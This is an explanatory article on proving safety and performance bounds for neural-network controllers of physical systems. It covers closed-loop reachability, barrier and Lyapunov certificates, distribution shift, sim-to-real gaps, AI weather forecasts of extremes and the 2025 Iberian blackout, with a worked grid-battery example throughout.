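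The most thorough remedy would be for a verifier to write out its proof step by step, so that a much simpler program could check it. Engineers would then need to trust the checker but not the verifier, which may be large, heavily optimised or written by an AI. The organisers of VNN-COMP list such proofs as a longer-term goal but do not yet require them.

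## Can a bound be proved for the controller and the physical system together?

The proof that the battery network's margin never falls below −2.5 MW covers each decision separately and assumes a charged battery. If demand stays at 140 MW, the network instructs the battery to supply 37.5 MW, which empties the 80 MWh battery in about two hours and eight minutes. The margin then drops from −2.5 to −40 MW, although the network's instruction has not changed. A check on single decisions cannot detect this drop because it gives the same result for every decision.

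The battery is also too small. Any controller would need 105 MWh from the battery to keep the power line within its limit through a three-and-a-half-hour peak that climbs evenly from 120 to 140 MW, so retraining would not fix the problem.

Engineers call the controller and the plant together a closed loop, because each action changes the plant's state and the new state determines the next action. If $x_k$ is the state at step $k$, $\pi$ the controller and $w_k$ a disturbance, a worst-case guarantee for the closed loop has the form

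$$x_{k+1}=F(x_k,\pi(x_k),w_k),\qquad J(x_k)\ge\gamma\quad\text{for all } k\le K,\ x_0\in X_0,\ w_k\in W$$

Here $X_0$ is the set of permitted starting states, $W$ the set of permitted disturbances, and $F$ the engineers' model of the plant. Every proof below is about some $F$, so the researchers' choice of $F$ matters a good deal.

### Computing every state the plant can reach

Reachability analysis follows a whole set of states through time. At each step, the verifier computes a set that contains everything the closed loop could do next:

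$$X_{k+1}\supseteq\{F(x,\pi(x),w):\ x\in X_k,\ w\in W\}$$

If $J(x)\ge\gamma$ for all $x$ in each set up to step $K$, the floor holds through step $K$. The sets may be larger than necessary, which makes the bound looser but keeps it sound.

In the battery example, suppose the battery starts full and demand varies freely between 120 and 140 MW. The network then draws between 25 and 37.5 MW, so after $t$ hours the battery has between $80-37.5t$ and $80-25t$ MWh left. After two hours, 5 to 30 MWh remain and the floor of −2.5 MW still holds. The floor stops holding at two hours and eight minutes, and by three hours and twelve minutes the battery is empty in every case. A three-and-a-half-hour peak therefore always ends with the line at least 20 MW over its limit.

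Most plants are harder because errors feed back into the calculation. Suppose a controller halves a deviation at every step, with $x_{k+1}=x_k+u_k$ and $u_k=-0.5x_k$. If $x_0$ lies between −1 and 1, the true range after one step is ±0.5, but interval arithmetic gives ±1.5 because it treats $x_k$ and $u_k$ as unrelated. The next step starts from that inflated range, so after ten steps the computed range is about ±58 and the controller looks unstable, even though the true range is about ±0.001.

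Verifiers limit this growth by using formulas instead of plain ranges. A Taylor model, for example, is a polynomial in the starting state plus a small interval for the remaining error. Verifiers also split the starting set into pieces, which takes time.

The best evidence on what current tools can do comes from ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools did on 12 control problems. Six cases from those problems appear below.

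| Problem | Plant states | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance from another | 6 | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 5 s | Two tools proved it, in 33 s and 58 min |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | One tool proved it, for starting ranges 40% as wide |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool proved it for the full starting set |
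| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | Two tools proved it, in 2 and 7 min |
| Same robot, training on sets of states | 4 | 6 s | All four tools proved it, in 2 to 33 s |

No plant had more than 12 states, and no controller had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. Verifiers that check only the network have handled 138 million parameters. None of the 12 problems is a power grid. Even a simple dynamic model of a grid has two state variables for each generator, an angle and a frequency, so 12 states would cover six generators. The set of solved problems is essentially the same as in 2025, although one tool became up to three and a half times faster.

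The number of decisions matters more than the length of time they span. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so ten seconds contain 500 rounds of feedback, and Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this is why most tools failed. A grid battery that acts once an hour makes only 24 decisions a day, which is an advantage for slow infrastructure. On the docking problem, simulated runs looked stable, but one tool's computed set "explodes over time", so nobody knows whether the controller is safe over the full range. The last two rows of the table seem more encouraging because they suggest that engineers can make a proof much easier to compute by changing how they train the controller.

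Two other results show that the verdict can change with details of $F$. Three tools modelled a pendulum's controller as acting every 0.05 seconds and proved the claim. A fourth modelled it as acting continuously and found a violation. Each result is correct for the system that the tool modelled. In an aircraft collision problem, the simulated pilot may choose among several accelerations after each instruction, but the tools fixed one way of choosing. For one starting climb rate, two tools proved safety if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration and disproved it if the pilot picks the one that brings the aircraft closer together.

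### Certificates that cover unlimited time

A reachability proof covers only the period that the verifier has computed. A certificate is a function of the state that settles the question without following any trajectory. For safety the usual kind is a barrier certificate, a function $B$ with three properties:

$$B(x)\le0 \text{ on } X_0,\qquad B(x)>0 \text{ on the unsafe set},\qquad B\big(F(x,\pi(x),w)\big)\le B(x)\text{ for all } x\in X,\ w\in W$$

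Here $X$ is the set of states the model covers. A closed loop that starts at or below zero and cannot rise will never reach the unsafe set.

The battery has a very simple one. Let $s$ be the stored energy and $r$ the number of hours left in the peak, and take

$$B=37.5\,r-s$$

In each hour the first term falls by 37.5, while the battery loses at most 37.5 MWh as long as demand stays at or below 140 MW, so $B$ cannot rise. $B$ is positive whenever the battery is empty with time still to go, so the battery cannot run out early if $B$ starts at or below zero, which means $s\ge37.5\,r$. A charge of 80 MWh is again enough for two hours and eight minutes. Covering the full peak requires 131 MWh. This is more than the 113 MWh that the network would draw if demand climbed evenly, because the certificate also covers a peak that stays at 140 MW throughout.

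For stability, meaning that the plant returns to its resting state after a disturbance, the corresponding tool is a Lyapunov function. With the resting state at zero and the plant described by $\dot x=f(x,u)$, the conditions are

$$V(0)=0,\qquad V(x)>0,\qquad \nabla V(x)\cdot f(x,\pi(x))<0\qquad\text{for } x\in X,\ x\ne0$$

$V$ behaves like the energy of a swing with friction, which can only decrease. The guarantee covers starting states with $V(x)\le\rho$, where $\rho$ is small enough that all such states lie inside $X$. From other starting states, a trajectory could leave $X$ while $V$ was still decreasing.

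Finding $V$ by hand for a neural controller is hard, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. A learner adjusts both networks until the conditions hold at a sample of states. A falsifier then searches the whole region for a state where they fail. The learner adds any counterexample to its sample and retrains, and this repeats until the falsifier proves that no counterexample exists. The falsifier is often an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of formulas. Some of these solvers work only to within a tolerance and may return false counterexamples, which leads to extra rounds of training, as Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) note in *Training with Hard Constraints*.

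Researchers first used this loop on plants with known equations. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, apply it to plants whose equations they partly infer from measurements. They assume $\dot x=A\,Z(x,u)$, where $Z$ is a list of functions chosen in advance and the data determine the matrix $A$. Near the resting state, both Lyapunov quantities approach zero and the solver cannot determine their signs, so they exclude a small ball around that state from the solver's check and prove stability inside it with a linear approximation. They also derive conditions that allow for errors in the data. But $Z$ has to contain every term that matters in the real plant, and the solver cannot check whether it does.

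A correct certificate can have no tolerance for error. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, give the example of a robot that can only move towards a wall. At distance $p$ it sets a speed $v\ge0$ for the next $T$ seconds, and the rule $p-Tv\ge0$ provably prevents a collision. But if the actual speed can be off by up to 1 mm per second, a robot set to stand still one metre from the wall may touch it after about 17 minutes. Braking earlier only postpones the collision, and a proof covering five seconds would probably not reveal the problem. If the robot can also reverse, the rule $p-T(v+\delta)\ge0$ prevents a collision for any speed error up to $\delta$.

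Teuber and colleagues found the same weakness in an adaptive cruise control rule that earlier researchers had proved safe. They changed the rule and proved that the new version tolerates bounded errors in sensing, computation and actuation for unlimited time. Their method starts with a logical proof about the plant that any controller obeying the rule is safe, so an ordinary network verifier only has to check single decisions against the rule. But somebody has to write the plant model and a safe rule by hand.

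### Proving performance as well as safety

Staying out of an unsafe set is a weak form of performance. Control engineers get a stronger one from dissipativity, which limits how much accumulated error a given amount of disturbance can cause. If $d_k$ is the disturbance, $e_k$ the error and $\Gamma$ a constant, the certificate $V\ge0$ has to satisfy

$$V(x_{k+1})-V(x_k)\le\Gamma^2|d_k|^2-|e_k|^2$$

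Adding this up over time makes the intermediate values of $V$ cancel, which leaves

$$\sum_k|e_k|^2\ \le\ V(x_0)+\Gamma^2\sum_k|d_k|^2$$

Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, train a controller and such a certificate together. They also require that a trajectory starting with $V(x)\le\rho$ never leaves that region, which serves the same purpose as a barrier certificate. During training, they use a gradient search to look for the worst violations, add these to the training data, and enlarge the region whenever the search stops finding any. After training, they use α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the network competition, to search for the largest $\rho$ for which it can prove the guarantee.

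Their main result is a certified region 78 times larger than the one from a conventional matrix-inequality method. That method encloses each nonlinear part of the system in a simple quadratic bound so that a fast optimisation program can solve the rest. Both experiments used the same simulated pendulum, which weighs 150 grams and has a motor at its pivot. The table lists the certified area in the plane of angle and angular speed.

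| Method | With a bound on accumulated error | Stability with an uncertain motor |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| α,β-CROWN, no further training | 8.2 (51 times) | 6.0 (7.6 times) |
| Certificate trained, controller fixed | 10.8 (67.5 times) | 7.1 (8.9 times) |
| Both trained | 12.5 (78.1 times) | 8.1 (10.2 times) |

Most of the gain came from the better verifier, which raised the area 51-fold before any training. Training the controller and certificate then enlarged it by about another 50%. The gradient search found violations in any region larger than 13.1, so the certified 12.5 is close to the best possible for that controller and certificate. The matrix method took two seconds, while the full procedure took 32 minutes, or nearly two hours for the uncertain motor.

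The performance bound is loose. Junnarkar and colleagues set $\Gamma$ to 100 and allow a disturbance of up to 0.075 newton-metres. Under a constant disturbance of that size, the inequality permits a root-mean-square error of 7.5, in radians and radians per second combined, whereas a pendulum is upside down at 3.1 radians. The bound is more informative for small or brief disturbances. The proof relies on the pendulum's equations in steps of 0.01 seconds, and in the second experiment it allows the motor's torque to differ from the command by up to 25 percent in any way. Allowing for this torque error is much more realistic than assuming an exact model.

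Contraction is another route to a performance bound. It requires any two trajectories to approach each other at a known rate:

$$D\big(x(t),x'(t)\big)\le e^{-ct}\,D\big(x(0),x'(0)\big)$$

where $D$ is a suitable measure of distance. A vehicle that strays from its planned path then returns to it at least that fast. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, trained a certified controller for a quadrotor model with ten states in under ten minutes, not counting compilation. They needed 1,024 checks where the obvious method needs more than $10^{30}$. They also rearranged the contraction formula so that interval arithmetic loses less information. In their small example, one version gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5 and an equivalent one gives −5 to 0. Only the second proves that the quantity is never positive,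 which is what contraction requires. Both trajectories must stay inside the certified region, though, and the certificate alone does not ensure that they do. The proof takes the quadrotor's equations as given.

Reinforcement-learning researchers had earlier tried to bound total reward directly. Kumar, Levine and Feizi did so in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) by adding random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to everything the controller observes. Suppose that total reward reaches some level with probability $p$ when nobody interferes. If an attacker then alters the observations by a total of at most $\varepsilon$ over the run, the probability is still at least

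$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\varepsilon/\sigma\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. With $p=0.99$ and $\varepsilon=\sigma$, that is 91 percent. The method needs no equations for the plant, because $p$ comes from test runs. But it protects only against corrupted measurements, and the added noise may make the controller worse on ordinary days. A cold snap changes the plant and its load, and this bound doesn't cover that. The newer certificates do allow for disturbances to the plant, at the price of needing a model of it.

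### Certificates for random disturbances

Some disturbances have no hard limit, and a worst-case guarantee would then have to allow for absurdly large ones. Kong and colleagues model such a plant with a stochastic differential equation, $dx=f(x,\pi(x))\,dt+g(x)\,dw$, in which $dw$ is continuous random noise. They look for a smooth function $V$ with

$$V\ge0 \text{ everywhere},\quad V\le1 \text{ on } X_0,\quad V\ge\beta \text{ on the unsafe set},\quad \mathcal G[V]<0 \text{ elsewhere outside the goal}$$

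where $\mathcal G[V]$ is the expected rate of change of $V$. The plant then reaches the goal without first entering the unsafe set with probability at least $1-1/\beta$. The reasoning is the same as for a gambler who starts with one pound and plays only losing games, and whose chance of ever holding £100 is at most 1 percent.

The bound that can be proved depends heavily on the choice of $V$. Suppose a controller pulls a single deviation $x$ back at rate $k$, so that $dx=-kx\,dt+g\,dw$ with constant $g$, and $x$ is measured in units of $g/\sqrt k$. The plant starts within 2 units of zero, the goal is to get within 1.1, and anything beyond 7 is unsafe. The function $V=x^2/4$ meets the conditions with $\beta=12.25$, which guarantees a success probability of about 92 percent. The function $V=e^{(x^2-4)/2}$ also meets them, with $\beta$ about 5.9 billion. The bound on the failure probability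 therefore drops from about one in 12 to about one in six billion with the same controller and plant. Training a network as the certificate is a way to search for functions like the second one when nobody can guess them.

The second figure depends entirely on the noise model, which assumes Gaussian disturbances of known strength even far into the tail, where nobody has measurements. The figure is also a probability per attempt to reach the goal, so engineers cannot compare it directly with a failure rate per hour.

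Kong and colleagues train $V$ in two ways. The first divides the region into cells, bounds the worst violation of each condition in every cell and trains until all the violations are zero. The conditions then hold everywhere, with no need for a separate verifier, but the number of cells grows so fast with dimension that the method is practical only up to about five dimensions. The second trains on random samples and scales to at least ten dimensions. The result is high confidence that the conditions hold except on a small part of the region. The bound $1-1/\beta$ requires them to hold on that part too, so this result does not give a probability that the plant is safe.

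### Controllers that are stable whatever they learn

Grid engineers can sometimes avoid the search for a certificate altogether. They choose one Lyapunov function in advance and restrict the network to shapes for which it always works. Frequency control is the standard example. When a power station fails, the grid's frequency drops, and generators and batteries have to respond within seconds. A common model of generator $i$ is

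$$\dot\theta_i=\omega_i,\qquad M_i\dot\omega_i=p_i-D_i\omega_i-u_i(\omega_i)-\sum_j b_{ij}\sin(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

where $\omega_i$ is the frequency deviation, $\theta_i$ the angle, $M_i$ the inertia, $D_i$ the natural damping, $p_i$ the fixed power balance and $b_{ij}$ the strength of the line to generator $j$. The controller removes power $u_i$ when the frequency is high and adds it when the frequency is low. If the grid has a resting frequency deviation $\omega^*$, an energy function $V$ for the whole grid changes at the rate

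$$\dot V=-\sum_i D_i(\omega_i-\omega^*)^2-\sum_i(\omega_i-\omega^*)\big(u_i(\omega_i)-u_i(\omega^*)\big)$$

The line terms cancel. The last sum cannot be negative if each $u_i$ never decreases as $\omega_i$ rises, so $V$ can only fall, and the grid settles as long as the disturbance is small enough for the generators to stay in step. Cui, Jiang and Zhang built this condition into neural networks in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2022). A network with one input and a series of kinks meets the condition if the slope after each kink is never negative. Training can adjust the curve freely within that limit, and even a badly trained controller will not destabilise the modelled grid, though it may perform poorly.

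Under this restriction, each controller responds only to its own local frequency, so it cannot use a forecast or a neighbour's measurements. It can never hold back power as the deviation grows, even if that would save energy for a worse moment. Stability means only that the frequency settles. The frequency could still dip far enough on the way to disconnect customers, so a performance floor needs a further proof. The model assumes lines without losses, constant voltages and controllers that act instantly. It also assumes that power is always available, but an empty battery breaks the rule because its output falls to zero whatever the frequency.

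Voltage control allows a similar construction, as Shi, Qu and colleagues showed in *Stability Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Voltage Control* (2022). In the simplest case, with one node, a device changes its reactive power at each step by $a$ times the voltage deviation, and each unit of reactive power moves the voltage by $h$. The deviation is then multiplied by $1-ah$ at every step, and it dies out only if

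$$0<a<\frac2h$$

This limits how strongly the controller can react to a sudden drop and requires a reliable upper limit on $h$. With $ah=1.5$, the multiplier is −0.5, so each deviation is half as large as the last and has the opposite sign. If an ice storm brings down one of two parallel lines and $h$ doubles, the multiplier becomes −2 and the deviation doubles in size at every step.

### A verified car in a real hallway

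Researchers rarely compare a closed-loop proof with the behaviour of a real machine. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) did so in *Case Study*, using a small racing car steered by a neural network that receives distance measurements from LiDAR, a laser scanner. They modelled the car with standard equations for low speed and the LiDAR with a geometric formula for the distance along each ray to the hallway walls. They trained 12 controllers that use 21 rays and tried to prove that each would keep the car at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds, including one right-angled turn.

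The researchers completed the proof for ten of the 12 controllers. The car could start anywhere in a 20 cm range, which they had to cut into slices of half a centimetre or less, and each slice took between one and six and a half hours on average. The verifier spent about a tenth of that time on the network and most of it on the plant and the sensor, because a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls and the verifier has to follow both possibilities. It nearly completed the proof for one controller with 41 rays, but the real scanner has 1,081.

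Each controller then drove ten times in a real hallway with the same dimensions. The ten verified controllers avoided the walls in 90 of 100 runs with most reflective surfaces covered, and in 64 of 100 with the hallway in its normal state. The proofs covered every run that matched the model, but the runs that crashed did not match it. A laser ray that bounces off a shiny surface does not return, so the scanner registers open space where there is a wall.

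Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe behaviour when the environment resembles the model. The comparison with the two unverified controllers only weakly supports this, because they avoided the walls in 19 of 20 runs with the surfaces covered. In the unmodified hallway they managed 8 of 20, but all eight successes came from one controller. The training algorithm seems to have mattered more than verification. The six verified controllers trained with TD3 were safe in 50 of 60 runs in the unmodified hallway, while the four trained with DDPG, an older algorithm, were safe in 14 of 40. Most of the DDPG controllers had also needed thinner slices before they could be verified, which suggests that a difficult proof can be a sign of a fragile controller.

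The researchers reproduced similar crashes in simulation by deleting five rays near the turn. None of their algorithms could train a controller to handle the missing rays.

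## What happens to a guarantee when conditions change?

The proofs about the racing cars were correct, but they applied only to a hallway without shiny walls. Every guarantee similarly depends on a set or mix of conditions and on a model of the plant, and reality can differ from these in four ways.

| Change | In the battery example | Proved floor of −2.5 MW, for demand of 120 to 140 MW | Failure rate of 1 in 100,000 hours, from simulated tests |
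|---|---|---|---|
| Known conditions become more frequent | Peaks come every two years instead of every ten | Still true | Five times too low |
| Conditions leave the certified region | Demand reaches 145 MW | Does not apply | Leaves such hours out |
| The plant changes | A parallel line fails and the limit drops to 80 MW | False | Far too low |
| The simulator was wrong from the start | In severe cold, the battery delivers a fifth less than instructed | Never true | Never true |

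The proof still holds if peaks become more frequent, because it covers every demand from 120 to 140 MW, however often each occurs. But more frequent peaks do raise the failure rate. Researchers call this kind of change in the mix of conditions "distribution shift".

The proof does not cover a demand of 145 MW. At that demand, the network would discharge the battery at its full 40 MW, the best action available, and the line would still be 5 MW over its limit. Engineers can easily extend the proof to 145 MW, but the floor then drops to −5 MW, and retraining cannot raise it.

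After the parallel line fails, full output from the battery would keep the remaining line at its 80 MW limit when demand is 120 MW. But the neural network's only input is demand, so it still has the battery supply 25 MW, which overloads the line by 15 MW. Engineers could train a network on outages and prove a minimum level of performance for each one, but a grid with 300 lines has 300 single outages and 44,850 pairs, and each changes the power-flow equations. The proofs by Giraud and colleagues cover only the case with every line in service.

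A guarantee based on a faulty simulator can fail even when real conditions stay the same. For example, the simulator may leave out the fifth of its output that a battery loses in severe cold. At 140 MW of demand, the battery then supplies 30 MW instead of the simulated 37.5 MW, and the overload is 10 MW instead of 2.5 MW. Tests on the real line would have included this loss if some of them had taken place in severe cold.

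### How much does the failure rate rise?

If engineers can limit how much the mix of conditions will change, they can correct a probabilistic guarantee for it. Let $P(x)$ be the probability density of condition $x$ in testing and $Q(x)$ its density in use, and let $p$ be the failure probability in testing. If no condition becomes more than $B$ times as likely, then

$$Q(\text{fail})=\int_{\text{fail}}Q(x)\,dx\ \le\ B\int_{\text{fail}}P(x)\,dx\ =\ B\,p$$

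With $B=5$, a failure probability of 1 in 100,000 can rise to at most 5 in 100,000. The battery network reaches this bound if peaks become five times as frequent, since all its overloads occur during peaks. Its overload time would then rise from 52 minutes per decade to four hours and twenty minutes.

A factor of five is not very cautious, because even if the climate doesn't change, an operator whose ten-year record contains a single peak could have a true rate as high as 4.7 peaks per decade, at 95 percent confidence.

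The same limit also gives a corrected floor on the average of the worst outcomes. The average over the worst share $a$ of hours in use is at least the average over the worst share $a/B$ in testing. For the battery network, the worst 0.004 percent of hours averaged +2.2 MW in testing. With $B=5$, the guaranteed average for the same share of hours in use drops to −1.5 MW.

But this correction allows nothing new. A condition with zero probability in testing must have zero probability in use, which rules out a demand of 145 MW. Total variation distance is a measure of change that does allow for new conditions. It is the largest difference between the two mixes in the probability of any event:

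$$\delta=\max_A|Q(A)-P(A)|,\qquad\text{so}\qquad Q(\text{fail})\le p+\delta$$

In effect, $\delta$ is the share of hours that would have to be replaced to turn the old mix into the new one. If engineers know only that $\delta$ is at most 0.001, the bound on the failure probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.00101, about a hundred times as high. A share of 0.001 is less than nine hours a year, but the bound has to allow for a failure in every one of them. More testing hardly helps, because even a controller that never failed in the old conditions would have a bound of 0.001.

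Engineers can also combine the corrections. If known conditions become at most five times as likely and new ones take up at most a share $\delta'$ of hours, the failure probability is at most $5p+\delta'$. To keep this near 1 in 10,000, new conditions must take up less than about half an hour a year.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a limit on the next one, without a model of what causes them. Suppose that an operator has recorded by how much demand exceeded its forecast on each of 99 cold evenings. If the next evening comes from the same mix, each of the 100 evenings is equally likely to have the largest error. The chance that the next error exceeds all the earlier ones is therefore at most 1 in 100, and a battery reserve equal to the largest past error will be enough with a probability of at least 99 percent. In general, for a miss probability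 $\alpha$ and $n$ past errors sorted from smallest to largest, the limit is the error in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

To apply this to a controller, engineers can record how far the real margin fell below the simulated one in each run. The method needs 99 runs instead of the earlier rule's 299 because its guarantee is weaker. Its 99 percent is an average over all the records the operator might have collected, while the earlier rule gives 95 percent confidence in the particular record the operator has.

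Versions of the method that allow for a bounded shift use the corrections above. If no condition becomes more than five times as likely, the operator needs 499 evenings instead of 99 for the same guarantee. If the shift is bounded by a total variation distance $\delta$, the operator must subtract $\delta$ from $\alpha$ before calculating the limit. For a target of 1 in 100,000 and a $\delta$ of 0.001, the result is negative, so no number of evenings is enough. When engineers know the ratio $Q(x)/P(x)$, they can weight each past error by it, as in importance sampling.

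An adaptive version makes no assumption about the shift at all. It updates its own miss setting after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\eta\,(\alpha-m_t)$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if the last limit was too low and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Each miss makes the next limit more cautious. Adding up these updates shows that over $T$ steps the share of misses exceeds $\alpha$ by at most about $1/(\eta T)$, whatever happens to the conditions. With hourly decisions, a target of 1 percent and $\eta=0.01$, that allows misses in up to 2.1 percent of the hours in a year. This is 188 hours, and more than half of them could fall in the same cold week. The proof also requires an infinite limit whenever $\alpha_t$ drops below zero, and no battery can provide an infinite reserve.

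### The gap between simulator and reality

When a guarantee comes from a simulator, engineers can try to measure how far the simulator is from the real plant and subtract the difference. Akella, Rosolia and Ames (2021), in *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems*, work out a floor of this kind:

$$\text{real floor}\ =\ \text{simulated floor}\ -\ \text{largest gap}\ -\ \text{allowance for random variation}$$

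One search is for the starting point with the worst simulated performance, and another is for the starting point where real and simulated runs differ most. Both use Bayesian optimisation, which places each new test where the estimated result is bad or very uncertain.

The method was tested on a Segway that had to keep its tilt below 0.95 radians. The simulated floor was a margin of 0.46 radians. Subtracting the gap of 0.38 and the allowance of 0.08 left a real floor of exactly zero, with a probability above 84 percent. Searching the "real" system directly gave a floor of 0.31 with a probability above 92 percent, but took 385 tests instead of 128.

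Individual runs can also fall below the guaranteed "floor", because it applies to the mean performance from the worst starting point minus a fifth of a standard deviation. The "real" Segway was the same simulator with random errors added to its starting position and angles. The later *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) uses an actual four-legged robot and measures a separate gap for each walking environment. That seems the right approach, because a gap measured on a flat floor is poor evidence of the gap on grass.

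In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022), the same researchers compare the robot with its simulator one step at a time and take the largest difference as the gap. As with the worst of 299 runs, 299 comparisons are enough to be 95 percent confident that at least 99 percent of future steps will stay within the gap. They then test the controller in the simulator with random disturbances up to that size. The controllers that passed this test worked on two kinds of real robot without further tuning.

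But a run contains many steps. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1 percent chance of exceeding the gap, 63 percent of runs will exceed it at least once. Engineers would need about 30,000 comparisons to limit that share to 1 percent without assuming independence.

The comparisons must also come from the conditions in which the controller will work. Suppose the battery operator compares the simulator with reality in 299 random hours and never finds a difference above 1 MW. Those hours will almost certainly miss the peak. In severe cold, at a demand of 125 MW, the weakened battery supplies 24 MW instead of 30 MW, a gap of 6 MW. Comparing one model with another does not solve this. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) lets the gap vary with the plant's state and the control action, which is less wasteful than using a single figure, but it measures the gap against a more detailed simulator.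 The result applies to the real plant only if that simulator resembles it.

### What happens to AI forecasts beyond past records

Weather forecasting provides a lot of evidence on how learned systems perform in conditions more extreme than their training data. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang attributes the AI models' poor results on records to their behaving "as if they had an implicit ceiling" at the values in their training data. The later studies of ensembles test this idea more directly by examining what happens as events exceed records by larger margins.

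Van Velthoven and colleagues used a score that penalises both missed records and false alarms. For heat forecasts two days ahead, four AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 percent better than the physics-based ensemble at the level of the old record. Their lead grew to 55 to 62 percent at two standard deviations above that level, where the standard deviation measures how much the local monthly maximum varies from year to year. The lead would have shrunk if the AI forecasts had a ceiling.

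But most of that lead came from hours without such heat. The physics-based ensemble predicted heat this far beyond the record about eight times as often as it happened, so a model could gain a lot by raising fewer false alarms. In the 28 cases with such heat, WeatherNext 2's error was 18 percent larger than the ensemble's. For a battery operator, a false alarm wastes some stored energy, while a missed extreme can overload the line, so a performance floor depends mainly on those 28 cases. Even a model that handled all 28 perfectly could have a failure rate as high as 10 percent in such heat, at 95 percent confidence, assuming the cases were independent.

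The ranking also depends on the reference data used to measure errors. Van Velthoven and colleagues rescored the older single forecasts for 2020 and found that the AI models had smaller errors on heat and cold records when the reference was ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather. The physics-based HRES did best when the reference was the starting conditions of ECMWF's own forecast. On wind records that occurred, HRES had smaller errors with either reference. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) concludes that the lead of HRES on records appears to be specific to one error measure. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that the AI models have more potential on extremes in most cases once all models get the same statistical correction.

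Correcting a model's forecasts can matter as much as the type of model. Wessel and colleagues found that a standard adjustment to the physics-based ensemble cut the share of heat records that exceeded every member's forecast to 9–16 percent, about the same as for WeatherNext 2.

Overall, the evidence counts against a general ceiling, but it does not transfer easily to grid controllers. Van Velthoven and colleagues point out that weather that sets a local record may resemble weather a globally trained model has seen elsewhere, but a controller trained on one town's demand has no other towns to learn from. According to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), Zhang's co-authors recommend adding simulated extremes to the training data. This would probably help a controller too, much like Venzke and colleagues' advice to train on a wider region.

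### A blackout on a mild spring day

Extreme conditions can occur without extreme weather. On 28 April 2025, a mild and sunny Monday, the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds and more than 50 million people lost power. No learned controller is known to have caused the collapse, but it is relevant here because it was outside the experience that the grid's planners relied on. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no comparable outage, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026).

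POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026) summarises the final report by a panel of 49 experts. On the morning of the blackout, solar and wind output were normal for the season and voltages were mostly within their limits. Shortly after noon, power began to oscillate between regions. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this also raised the voltage. Absorbing reactive power holds voltage down, but many renewable plants were set to absorb an amount that depended on their output. When their output fell, they absorbed less, so the voltage rose further and plants began to disconnect. Each disconnection pushed the voltage higher, and the grid lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds. The automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse.

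The morning of the Iberian blackout would have fallen within the operating domain of a guarantee defined by ranges of demand, temperature and renewable output. The danger came from a combination of factors, of which the ENTSO-E panel identified at least 15, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report* (2026). Even if each factor is simply present or absent, 15 factors produce 32,768 combinations to test.

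*'Perfect storm' behind 2025 Iberia blackout* (The Citizen, 2026) reports that investigators could not establish what caused the initial surge because data were missing, so nobody can be sure that a simulator reproduces the event correctly. This could soon matter for learned controllers, because the panel also recommends automated voltage control that reacts faster than human operators. Recovery from a blackout is partly unknown too. Spain's competition regulator warned in October 2026 that the process for restoring supply had never been fully tested (González, 2026, *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures*).

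### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

If engineers cannot rule out new conditions, they can try to detect them in time to hand control to something simpler. Detectors commonly measure the distance between an input and the training data, or look for low confidence in the network's output. This can recover much of what the total variation correction loses. Suppose that new conditions take up a share $\delta$ of hours, that the detector misses a share $m$ of those, and that the plant is safe whenever the alarm goes off. Then

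$$Q(\text{fail})\le p+m\,\delta$$

With $\delta=0.001$ and a miss rate of 5 percent, the bound on the failure probability is 6 in 100,000 instead of 101 in 100,000. A miss rate of 1 percent would lower it to 2 in 100,000.

The miss rate $m$ is hard to establish. To show with 95 percent confidence that it is below 1 percent, engineers must test the detector on 299 unfamiliar conditions, and it must catch them all. Those conditions must also come from the mix of new conditions that the plant will face, which nobody can sample in advance. For example, a detector that catches every heatwave in simulation may still miss an ice storm.

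Some changes don't show up in the controller's inputs. In the battery example, a demand of 120 MW looks the same whether or not the parallel line has failed, so detecting the failure requires a separate measurement of the line. The detector can also easily miss unusual combinations of inputs. If it checks demand and battery charge separately, it will accept a high demand with a nearly empty battery as long as each value has occurred before. In Spain, people rather than a learned detector were watching the grid, and according to the panel's report, no one identified a risk even as voltages neared critical thresholds.

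An alarm is also little help in predicting what the controller will do. Lohn (2020) makes this objection to detection as a whole in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, and argues that the performance of neural networks often declines gradually outside the training data instead of collapsing. In the battery network, for example, if the training data stopped at 125 MW, a demand of 130 MW is unfamiliar, but the line still has a margin of 2.5 MW.

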